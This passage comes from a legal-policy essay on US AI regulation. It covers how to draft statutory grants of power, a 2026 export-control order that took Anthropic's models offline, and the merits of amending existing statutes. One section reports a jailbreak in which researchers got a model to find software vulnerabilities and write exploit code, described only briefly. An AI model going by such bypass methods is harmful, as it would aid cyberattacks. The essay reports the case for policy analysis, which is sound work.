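Deregulators have used *Loper Bright* to justify repealing rules. Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy argued in November 2024 that the decision, together with *West Virginia*, implied that many federal rules were unlawful. In April 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum directing agencies to repeal rules that conflicted with a list of Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*, and encouraging them to skip notice and comment where the law allowed. The administration has also argued that *Babbitt v. Sweet Home*, a 1995 case upholding a broad definition of harm to endangered species, left room for a narrower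 one.

Judges owe these repeals no deference either, so an agency that says its statute never allowed a rule has to persuade a court that this is the best reading. If it succeeds, a later administration cannot bring the rule back without Congress. This is systemic retrenchment in Pierson's sense, and it lasts longer than a repeal on policy grounds, which the next administration could undo by giving good reasons. Companies can lose from this too. Kim (2026), in *For Associations, the New Era of Administrative Law Brings Opportunities and Risks*, warns trade associations that rules their members depend on are now less secure.

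### Writing a grant of power

Congress can avoid much of this uncertainty by saying who decides what. Consider two ways to write a duty to test AI models. The first is short and vague:

> A developer of an advanced AI model shall test the model for safety before release. The Secretary may issue regulations necessary to carry out this Act.

The second gives the Secretary specific decisions to make:

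> (a) Before releasing a covered model, a developer shall test it for dangerous capabilities, using methods the Secretary prescribes by regulation, and shall send the Secretary the results. (b) The Secretary shall define "covered model" and "dangerous capabilities" by regulation, after considering training compute, performance on tests of cyberattack and biological weapons skills, and the harm that misuse could cause. (c) Dangerous capabilities shall include, at a minimum, the ability to give substantial help in making a biological weapon. (d) The Secretary may delay a release for up to 60 days if the results do not meet standards the Secretary sets by regulation.

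A court would probably treat them as follows:

| Question | Vague version | Express version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models does the duty cover? | The judge decides what "advanced" means | The Secretary decides, and the judge checks the reasoning |
| Can the Secretary require outside testers? | Doubtful, since the act puts the duty on developers | Arguable, since "methods" may not include who runs the test |
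| Can the Secretary delay a release? | Almost certainly not, because Congress never clearly said so | Yes, for up to 60 days |
| Can a later Secretary change the rules? | Yes, unless a court has already fixed the meaning | Yes, with good reasons, but not below the minimum in (c) |

The second sentence of the vague version is a housekeeping grant that uses the word "necessary." The Court cited the phrase "appropriate and necessary" as a sign of discretion, but Hickman and Wildermuth point out that Congress had tied that phrase to a particular problem, pollution from power plants. In the vague version, "necessary" could refer to anything in the act.

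The discretion that helps the Secretary win in court under the express version would also let a hostile successor define "covered model" so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies. The minimum in paragraph (c) limits this risk for capabilities, much as the Affordable Care Act lists eight criteria that insurance plans must meet "at a minimum". Congress could add a minimum for models too. It could also adopt a standard like the one in the Endangered Species Act, which requires officials to decide whether to list a species solely on the "best scientific and commercial data available". A Secretary who ignored clear test results would then be easier to sue.

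The larger risk is that the Secretary never writes the rules, which would leave developers with a duty to test but no definition of what to test. Hickman and Wildermuth describe tax requirements that Congress created but that do not apply until the Treasury issues regulations. Other tax provisions take effect on their own, and the Treasury only adds detail. An AI statute could take the second approach by covering every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and accepting any documented test method, until the Secretary issues better rules.

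## The June 2026 export-control order as a test case

Under a clause like paragraph (d) above, a Secretary could delay a model's release for up to 60 days. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had no such clause and relied on export-control law, which Congress wrote to regulate what Americans send abroad. Within hours of his letter imposing restrictions, Anthropic had shut off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. Lutnick withdrew the restrictions 18 days later.

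### From a voluntary framework to a shutdown

A month earlier, in *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) had asked whether the president could force developers to submit models for government vetting. They found no clear authority in the Defense Production Act, emergency economic powers or the Communications Act of 1934, and did not consider export controls. They proposed voluntary testing in the two or three weeks before a release.

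President Trump also chose a voluntary approach. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order gave officials 60 days to design a framework for sharing models with the government. According to the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

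Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, including those inside the United States and on its own staff. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions but threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

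Under a second letter, dated 26 June, Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and its foreign employees could work on that model. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands. The broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had first agreed to conditions, including one about proactively detecting security problems. Access returned on 1 July.

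OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and identified them to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

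### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic responded.

In the government's version, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the export controls a reluctant last resort. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's response to the problem had led to the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*). In July a House member asked Jeffrey Kessler, head of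 the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models (S&P Global, 2026).

In its first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and complained that officials had offered only verbal evidence. By the end of June, it had tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which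 blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's version is easier to check, because it named the models it tested and the government has published no evidence. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and in its 30 June account it did not address Sacks's claim that it had refused to act. Its tests covered only the bugs in Amazon's report. Officials may have worried more about what else a bypass could unlock in a model with such strong hacking skills, though they have not explained this publicly.

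Many people also suspected that a grudge motivated the order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. In late August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI use, as NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported. That ruling does not show that Commerce had the same motive. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, and without published reasons, outsiders cannot rule that motive out.

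### Whether export law allowed the order

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Lutnick had cited two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce can set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act. BIS can use it to inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, because of an unacceptable risk that they will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

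The order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, like the one Nvidia received in 2022, and such letters need no notice and comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly about semiconductor sales to China, usually to restrict deals with specific buyers and often shortly before issuing a public rule. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national in the world.

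The letter's breadth is hard to reconcile with section 744.22. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the provision names particular countries, while the letter required a licence for a Canadian engineer as well as a Russian officer. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

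The other provision, Section 4817, has a procedural problem. It also sets out an interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. In a letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether his department had followed that process. Kessler told Congress a month later that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give on licence applications, but this does not answer the question about public notice.

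Commerce also had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. Sending the weights abroad would clearly count. Inside the United States, the department relies on the deemed-export rule, which treats a "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country. An Anthropic engineer from India who works directly with the weights probably receives technology under this rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls weights the cleanest fit for export law. But customers never receive the weights; they send prompts to a model running on a server and get answers back.

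The hardest part of the theory is showing that the answer "releases" technology, and the department's past statements count against it. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release either. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export. In January 2026, the House also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

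Commerce has two possible replies. One depends on distillation, in which people train their own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model, giving foreigners access to it might amount to giving them the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude object code. The comparison is good but imperfect, because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities this way.

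The other reply is that the models' answers might themselves be controlled technology, which under the regulations includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for a foreign user, that code might qualify, and sending it would plainly release it. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers or name the controlled items those answers would help someone build. Rozenshtein, who raised this argument, thinks it could justify a blanket ban only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. Whether they could depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

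Three days after the letter arrived, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's supply chain label, which he thought legally dubious. The Harvard Law Review essay called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". It found that doing the same thing through Treasury sanctions under the emergency economic powers act would have been even weaker legally, partly because the act exempts informational materials. Sanctions officials also have no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

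Commerce could probably have restricted foreign employees' access to the weights, but it had a much weaker case for cutting off foreign customers, which is what shut the models down. After *Loper Bright*, the department's earlier opinions would also have made its new reading of "release" less persuasive to a judge. A challenger could also have raised the major questions doctrine.

The Center for American Progress makes a less convincing objection, that the letter is in stark contradiction with Executive Order 14409, which was signed ten days earlier and disclaims mandatory licensing. But the disclaimer only prevents officials from treating the order's section on frontier models as a source of licensing power, and Lutnick claimed his power from a statute.

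### A lawsuit that ended too early

Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes litigation software, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued, among other claims, that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

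Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on Commerce's legal theory, so the department can use it again.

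This could easily happen again. An 18-day order can do a lot of damage to a customer's business but will usually end before a court decides whether it was lawful. The August ruling against the Pentagon came about six months after the action at issue. A developer under such an order also has a strong reason to negotiate, as Anthropic did, because it would be suing the official who can restore its product.

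### The gap after the AI Diffusion Rule

Commerce had to improvise partly because the administration had stopped enforcing the one public export rule on frontier models, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Issued in January 2025, the rule controlled exports of closed model weights and created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Its new control category for weights, 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). In May 2025 Kessler told his enforcement staff to ignore the rule (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*), and the department promised a replacement.

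The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months after that point, though many accounts describe it as already rescinded. The law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. Commerce formally removed most of it, including category 4E091, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

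Enforcing the rule would not have solved the June problem. It controlled model weights, so customers could still have sent prompts to Fable 5, and a threshold based on training compute does not address jailbreaks. But developers would have known in advance which models officials considered sensitive. The administration dropped the rule because it believed the requirements would burden companies and stifle innovation. A year later it imposed a much harsher restriction on a single company by private letter. Just Security concluded that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except one-off private orders.

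The November rule instead regulates remote access through the hardware. It requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Commerce therefore does not have to argue that using a computer remotely is an export. The rule took effect at once, but it has a published threshold and a 60-day comment period. Commerce has issued no comparable rule for access to models.

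### A framework without a public text

The framework that Trump ordered in June was due at the start of August, and a White House official told Axios that officials had finished it on time (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. At a meeting on 4 August, the administration told several technology companies that it would not publish the text.

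Only a select group of companies would know the details of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public does not know which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are, or who the trusted partners are. The secrecy may weaken the scheme. People in the industry told Semafor that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer, because they know too little about what they would be joining (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

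At the end of that month, six companies signed the White House pledges on auditors and internal controls. Trump called the pledges "morally binding", but the White House did not announce any way to enforce them, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Kessler more bluntly tied the voluntary framework to BIS's power to limit a model's spread. When Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to do so. Lutnick's order may therefore have had a lasting effect even though he withdrew it. The best evidence is OpenAI's staggered release, though OpenAI may also have had other reasons to agree, and it described the arrangement as a short-term step.

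### Whether speed justified the method

The order shows how much force an old statute can have. Lutnick took a commercial model off the market in one evening, without a published standard or a hearing. Commerce took far longer to begin collecting reports under Executive Order 14110. Anthropic could return its models to the market only by satisfying Lutnick, who also reserved the right to reimpose licence requirements if circumstances changed.

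Defenders of the order can argue that the government had to act quickly. If a foreign intelligence service could have used Fable 5 to attack American networks, months of notice and comment would have been far too slow, and a detailed public explanation might have drawn attention to the bypass. This is a good argument for acting first on 12 June, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic got no formal hearing the following week, or why officials have published no criteria in the nearly six months since. A statute could allow an emergency order and require reasons and an appeal soon afterwards.

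Export law was also an odd tool for this danger, because the letter restricted foreigners but an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that learns to do this could obey a similar letter by cutting off only foreigners, leaving the model available to American attackers. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders the model was meant to help.

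Critics who rarely agree on regulation reached similar conclusions. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". Londoño opposes a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for AI, but thinks the current system might be worse, because the FDA must at least make decisions on technical grounds and allow appeals. The left-leaning Center for American Progress fears favouritism, pointing out that a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other.

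In a letter dated 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for its legal authorities, its criteria, and a way for companies to rebut its findings (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown. That rise reflects investors' expectations, which are weaker evidence than a count of customers who switched.

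Rozenshtein, Cato, the Center for American Progress, the senators and Anthropic all want Congress to write the process into a statute, but they disagree about how much power the statute should grant. Londoño wants a regime that covers only significant risks and leaves most development to industry. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

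## Targeted amendments to existing statutes

In June, the Commerce Department had to argue that answering a foreigner's prompt "releases" technology. Congress could make that argument unnecessary by adding a few words to the export-control act.

Supporters make several arguments for amending old statutes, each of which holds in some cases but not others. They argue that an amendment gives the agency explicit power, so judges don't have to read AI into wording from 1950 or 1970. The agency already exists, along with its court rulings and the groups that defend it. Legislators have less to agree on than they would with a free-standing act, and a short amendment can be attached to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. If all of these claims hold, an amendment gets most of the legal strength of a new statute for much less political effort.

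### Export controls and remote use

Of the amendments, the Remote Access Security Act would have mattered most in June. Its text, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), consists almost entirely of small edits to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bill adds "remote access" wherever the old act mentions exports and transfers, so the licensing rules, penalties and investigative powers would also cover remote access.

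The new definition applies when a foreign person reaches an item under US jurisdiction through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than where the item is. The Commerce Secretary must also have determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers negligent access, but the bill does not change the standard for criminal guilt.

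Export law counts software and technology as items, so a model on an American server would probably qualify. A Canadian who sent it prompts would then be using an item remotely, which would fix the largest weakness in the legal case for the order to Anthropic. But the House debate was mostly about chips. Representative Huizenga argued that China shouldn't be able to rent what it cannot buy. Representative Baumgartner said the bill covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but its text covers any "foreign person". Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would start from the text. A developer could still cite the debate to argue that Congress never knowingly gave Commerce control over the foreign customers of every American AI company.

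The amendment would also keep the procedures of the 2018 act, which exempts most of Commerce's work under it from notice and comment and from ordinary judicial review. Commerce relied on that act to issue its November chip rule without prior comment, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The bill requires the Secretary to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations on remote access, but a private letter to one company is probably not a regulation. The bill would therefore have made the June order much easier to defend in court without requiring published reasons or a hearing.

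The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with only Republicans voting no, as Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) reported. The bill had cleared committee 51 to 0. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but died in the Senate. Senator McCormick introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House bill went to the same committee. Two years after the first House vote, neither bill has become law, although almost nobody opposes the amendment. Proposing a narrow amendment reduces objections but doesn't secure time on the Senate floor.

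Commerce has meanwhile dealt with part of the problem under the existing text. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) required buyers of certain chips bound for China to screen out unauthorised remote users. The November rule on data-centre chips went further, and also gave data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence. It made assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

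The amendment would add a secure legal basis. Commerce abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in a few months, but no Secretary could abolish a power written into the act, only leave it unused. Representative Amo told the House that the bill demands action, but under its definition nothing counts as remote access until the Secretary has found a serious risk. A narrower bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would only let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

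### Planned updates to medical devices

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, shows what an amendment can do when a strong regulator already exists. Many medical devices need FDA clearance or approval before sale, and a significant change usually needs a new submission. This works well for a hip implant but poorly for AI software, whose maker may want to retrain it every few months and must either file repeatedly or leave a worse version in use.

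Under section 515C, the maker can send the FDA a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. If the agency accepts the plan, later changes that follow it need no new submission. According to the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

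The plan for a program that detects strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner, provided that the program still finds at least a stated share of strokes in a fixed test set. The maker can release the retrained version if it passes. The plan doesn't cover a version that fails, or a change that makes the program detect tumours as well. The original device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak product approved on the promise of improving it.

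Before Congress acted, the FDA had published the idea in a 2019 discussion paper and, in February 2020, authorised software for guiding heart ultrasound scans with such a plan attached. The amendment gave that practice a firm statutory basis. Under it, the Secretary "may approve" a plan, which is the kind of express discretion that judges have respected since *Loper Bright*.

Device makers have been slow to adopt predetermined change control plans. By mid-2025 the FDA's public list included more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, only a small minority of which had a plan. Many of the others reached the market before the amendment, so that share understates uptake among newer devices. In 2024 the FDA also proposed guidance on these plans for devices in general.

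Section 515C is a poor guide to how easily a frontier safety amendment would pass. The industry wanted it because it relieves companies of paperwork, whereas a testing duty would impose a cost. That relief is also valuable only because selling a device without authorisation is already illegal. The same mechanism could work well for frontier models, which developers also update constantly, but no developer needs approval for the first version.

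### Two European directives

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed two liability laws. The first revised the Product Liability Directive of 1985, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether software counted as a product under that directive. The second, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing under national laws that do require fault. Courts could have ordered providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a provider's fault had caused the system's harmful output.

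The European Parliament approved the revised Product Liability Directive in March 2024 by 543 votes to 6, and national governments followed that October. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own update introduced, or for failing to provide an update needed for safety. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a judge can presume the defect or the causal link.

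The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement.

The 1985 rules probably helped the product directive pass. Every member state had applied them for decades, so negotiators argued about additions to a shared text. The AI directive dealt with fault rules, which differ from country to country and which governments are protective of. The product directive also took over some of the help with evidence that the AI directive offered, which made the AI directive look less necessary. Timing may have mattered most. Negotiators settled the product directive in December 2023, while the AI directive waited for the AI Act to be finished, and by 2025 the Commission was under pressure to cut regulation.

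The two directives show that legislators can agree to extend an old liability regime to AI while failing to agree on a separate one. Although the same institution proposed both on the same day for related problems, their later timetables and their content differed, so the comparison can't establish that the legal route made the difference. The AI Act also weakens any general claim that amendments pass more easily, because it was entirely new, far longer than either directive, and still became law in 2024.

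The Product Liability Directive does not cover everything that the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have. It compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A person rejected by a biased hiring system cannot claim under it and would have to sue under national rules, which the withdrawn directive would have made easier to use.

### Bills that have to pass

A small amendment that can't get its own time in the Senate can be added to a larger bill. For AI, the main vehicle is the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 came this way. The Export Control Reform Act itself became law as part of the defence bill signed in August 2018, according to a Commerce rule in the Federal Register (2025).

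A small group of negotiators decides what gets into the NDAA, and their decisions can change from one year to the next. In December 2024 they left out limits on American investment in Chinese technology, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). A year later they included such limits but dropped the GAIN AI Act, a chip-export measure, as MeriTalk reported. Nvidia had lobbied against that act with White House support.

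In 2026 the chip measures came back stronger. By July, three of them were due to go into the Senate's version, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed. The three are:

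- The AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and includes language on remote access that McCormick backs.
- The Chip Security Act, under which Commerce would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
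- The MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands.

Faisal also reported that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned the work. Neither chamber had voted on the final defence bill by early December, so all three could still change or be dropped.

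The remote-access language may therefore become law as part of a defence bill that legislators will judge mostly on other grounds. But measures are easier to add to such a bill if they can be presented as national defence. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the last defence act included an AI steering committee for senior Pentagon officials and an assessment framework for models the Pentagon uses. A duty on developers to test models before selling them to Americans would be harder to add.

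Members can also attach amendments to reauthorisation bills, which Congress has to pass to renew a programme whose legal authority is expiring. For example, the FDA's power to charge companies review fees expires every five years. In 2022 members tried to attach a large package of other FDA changes to the renewal, but Congress removed most of it in September to meet the deadline. Congress later passed much of the package in the year-end spending law, which also contains section 515C.

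Renewal deadlines work only if Congress takes them seriously. In *Reinvigorating congressional reauthorizations*, a memo to a House committee, the political scientist E. Scott Adler argued that Congress has increasingly abandoned regular renewals and that some committees have lost the staff who knew how to handle them. Members instead keep programmes running with stopgap funding.

In 2006 Congress used a spending bill to create security standards for private plants that hold dangerous chemicals. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the extension without a full debate, and the authority lapsed. A security rule for AI companies that depended on renewal could lapse in the same way. The older export-control statute also lapsed, in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep its rules in force until 2018. The 2018 act that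 replaced it has no general expiry date, which is a good reason to prefer it for AI provisions.

### The danger of opening a statute

Anyone who asks Congress to change one section of a law gives the law's opponents a chance to change the others. After the Federal Trade Commission proposed restricting television advertising to children, for example, Congress used the agency's 1980 authorising bill to stop it from basing that rule on unfairness. When Congress next reauthorised the agency, in 1994, it added to the statute the three-part test for unfairness that now limits what the commission can do about AI.

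Environmental groups have often preferred to keep an imperfect old law rather than risk a new vote on it. Congress's authorisation of funds for the Endangered Species Act expired in 1992, and conservationists have mostly been content to let yearly spending bills keep funding it. They had reason to be cautious, because in 2005 the House passed a rewrite, by 229 votes to 193, that would have removed the act's protection of critical habitat. The bill did not pass the Senate.

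In the same year, President George W. Bush's Clear Skies bill failed in committee on a 9–9 vote. It would have set national caps on sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury from power plants. Environmental groups opposed it because it would also have loosened or delayed parts of the Clean Air Act, and they thought that enforcing the act as it stood would clean the air faster. Opposing a weak bill is different from refusing to seek a strong one, but these groups similarly judged that the existing law was better than what that Congress would probably have put in its place.

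Democrats later amended the Clean Air Act without putting its core provisions at risk. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 added new sections, including a $27 billion climate investment fund and a charge on methane leaks. It passed with no Republican votes through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by simple majority and restricts unrelated amendments. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to repeal the fund and postpone the methane charge until 2034, while the permit system from the 1970s stayed in the statute. An amendment may not last as long as the act around it, especially if only one party voted for it.

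Existing case law can be the main obstacle to reform, and the Toxic Substances Control Act is the best-known example. The 1976 act let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market and made them hard to restrict. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos. In 1991 an appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. For the next 25 years the agency barely used its power to restrict existing chemicals.

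In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement, told the agency to judge whether a chemical is unsafe without considering cost, and set deadlines and minimum numbers for reviews. The House passed the reform 403 to 12, and the Senate passed it by voice vote. In 2024 the agency banned ongoing uses of chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that Americans still imported.

Two conditions made that reopening safe. Advocates had little to lose because the old act was so weak, and the chemical industry also wanted changes, since states were passing their own restrictions and customers had lost confidence in federal oversight. In exchange for stronger federal powers, the industry got limits on new state rules, a concession that split the environmental movement. Congress authorized the agency to collect fees from chemical companies for only ten years, so supporters of the reform faced another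 negotiation in 2026.

The statutes most useful for AI vary widely by this standard. The Export Control Reform Act looks fairly safe to open now, because the strongest pressure in both parties is for tighter controls on China. The FTC Act looks risky, given the commission's history and its recent reversal on Rytr. The Defense Production Act is already open because of its expiry date. If advocates asked for an explicit AI reporting duty in the pending House bill to renew it, they might get one or might prompt someone to exempt AI companies from section 705.

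Sponsors can reduce the risk through procedure. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act under suspension of the rules, which bars floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. This protects the text of a bill with very broad support. A contested safety rule wouldn't get two thirds, so it would need a normal debate, where opponents could weaken it by adding easier alternatives.

### Where no agency oversees development

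An amendment needs an existing statute that already does something similar. For some of the aims of AI safety rules, Congress has one. For the most demanding, it doesn't:

| Aim | Statute Congress could amend | What the amendment could add | What it would still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports to government | Defense Production Act | An explicit duty to report large training runs | The duty would end whenever Congress let section 705 lapse |
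| Limits on foreign use | Export Control Reform Act | Power over remote access | Use by Americans, and dangers before release |
| Security of model weights | Export Control Reform Act | Security conditions on licences | Developers that need no licence |
| Testing before release | National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act | A permanent testing office | Any power to make a developer take part |
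| Power to stop a domestic release | No close match | Little without a new regulator | Nearly everything |

No federal agency has general responsibility for what happens inside an AI company while it trains a model and tests it internally. The FDA can approve a plan for updating a device because it already had reviewers, a definition of safety and a ban on unauthorised sales before AI. Congress could add a single sentence to an existing law telling the Commerce Department to license frontier models, but the department would also need definitions, technical staff, deadlines and an appeals process. An amendment that supplied all of these would amount to a new statute.

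Congress could instead give CAISI a statutory basis now and add powers later. Section 515C offers some encouragement, since in it Congress endorsed a method the FDA had already tried. But before CAISI could enforce anything, a later Congress would have to remove the pending bill's bar on using the information developers share to regulate them. By then, developers would be used to the arrangement and have reason to defend it.

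## AI statutes already passed and what became of them

An amendment that set up a regulator for AI development would in effect be a new act. There are three arguments for writing such an act. First, only a new statute can put duties directly on the developers of frontier models. Second, it can give the job of regulating them to an agency with suitable powers, whereas in June the Commerce Department had to rely on export law. Third, a vote by the current legislature would provide a fresh mandate, which should satisfy both judges who want clear permission and critics who object to old majorities deciding new questions.

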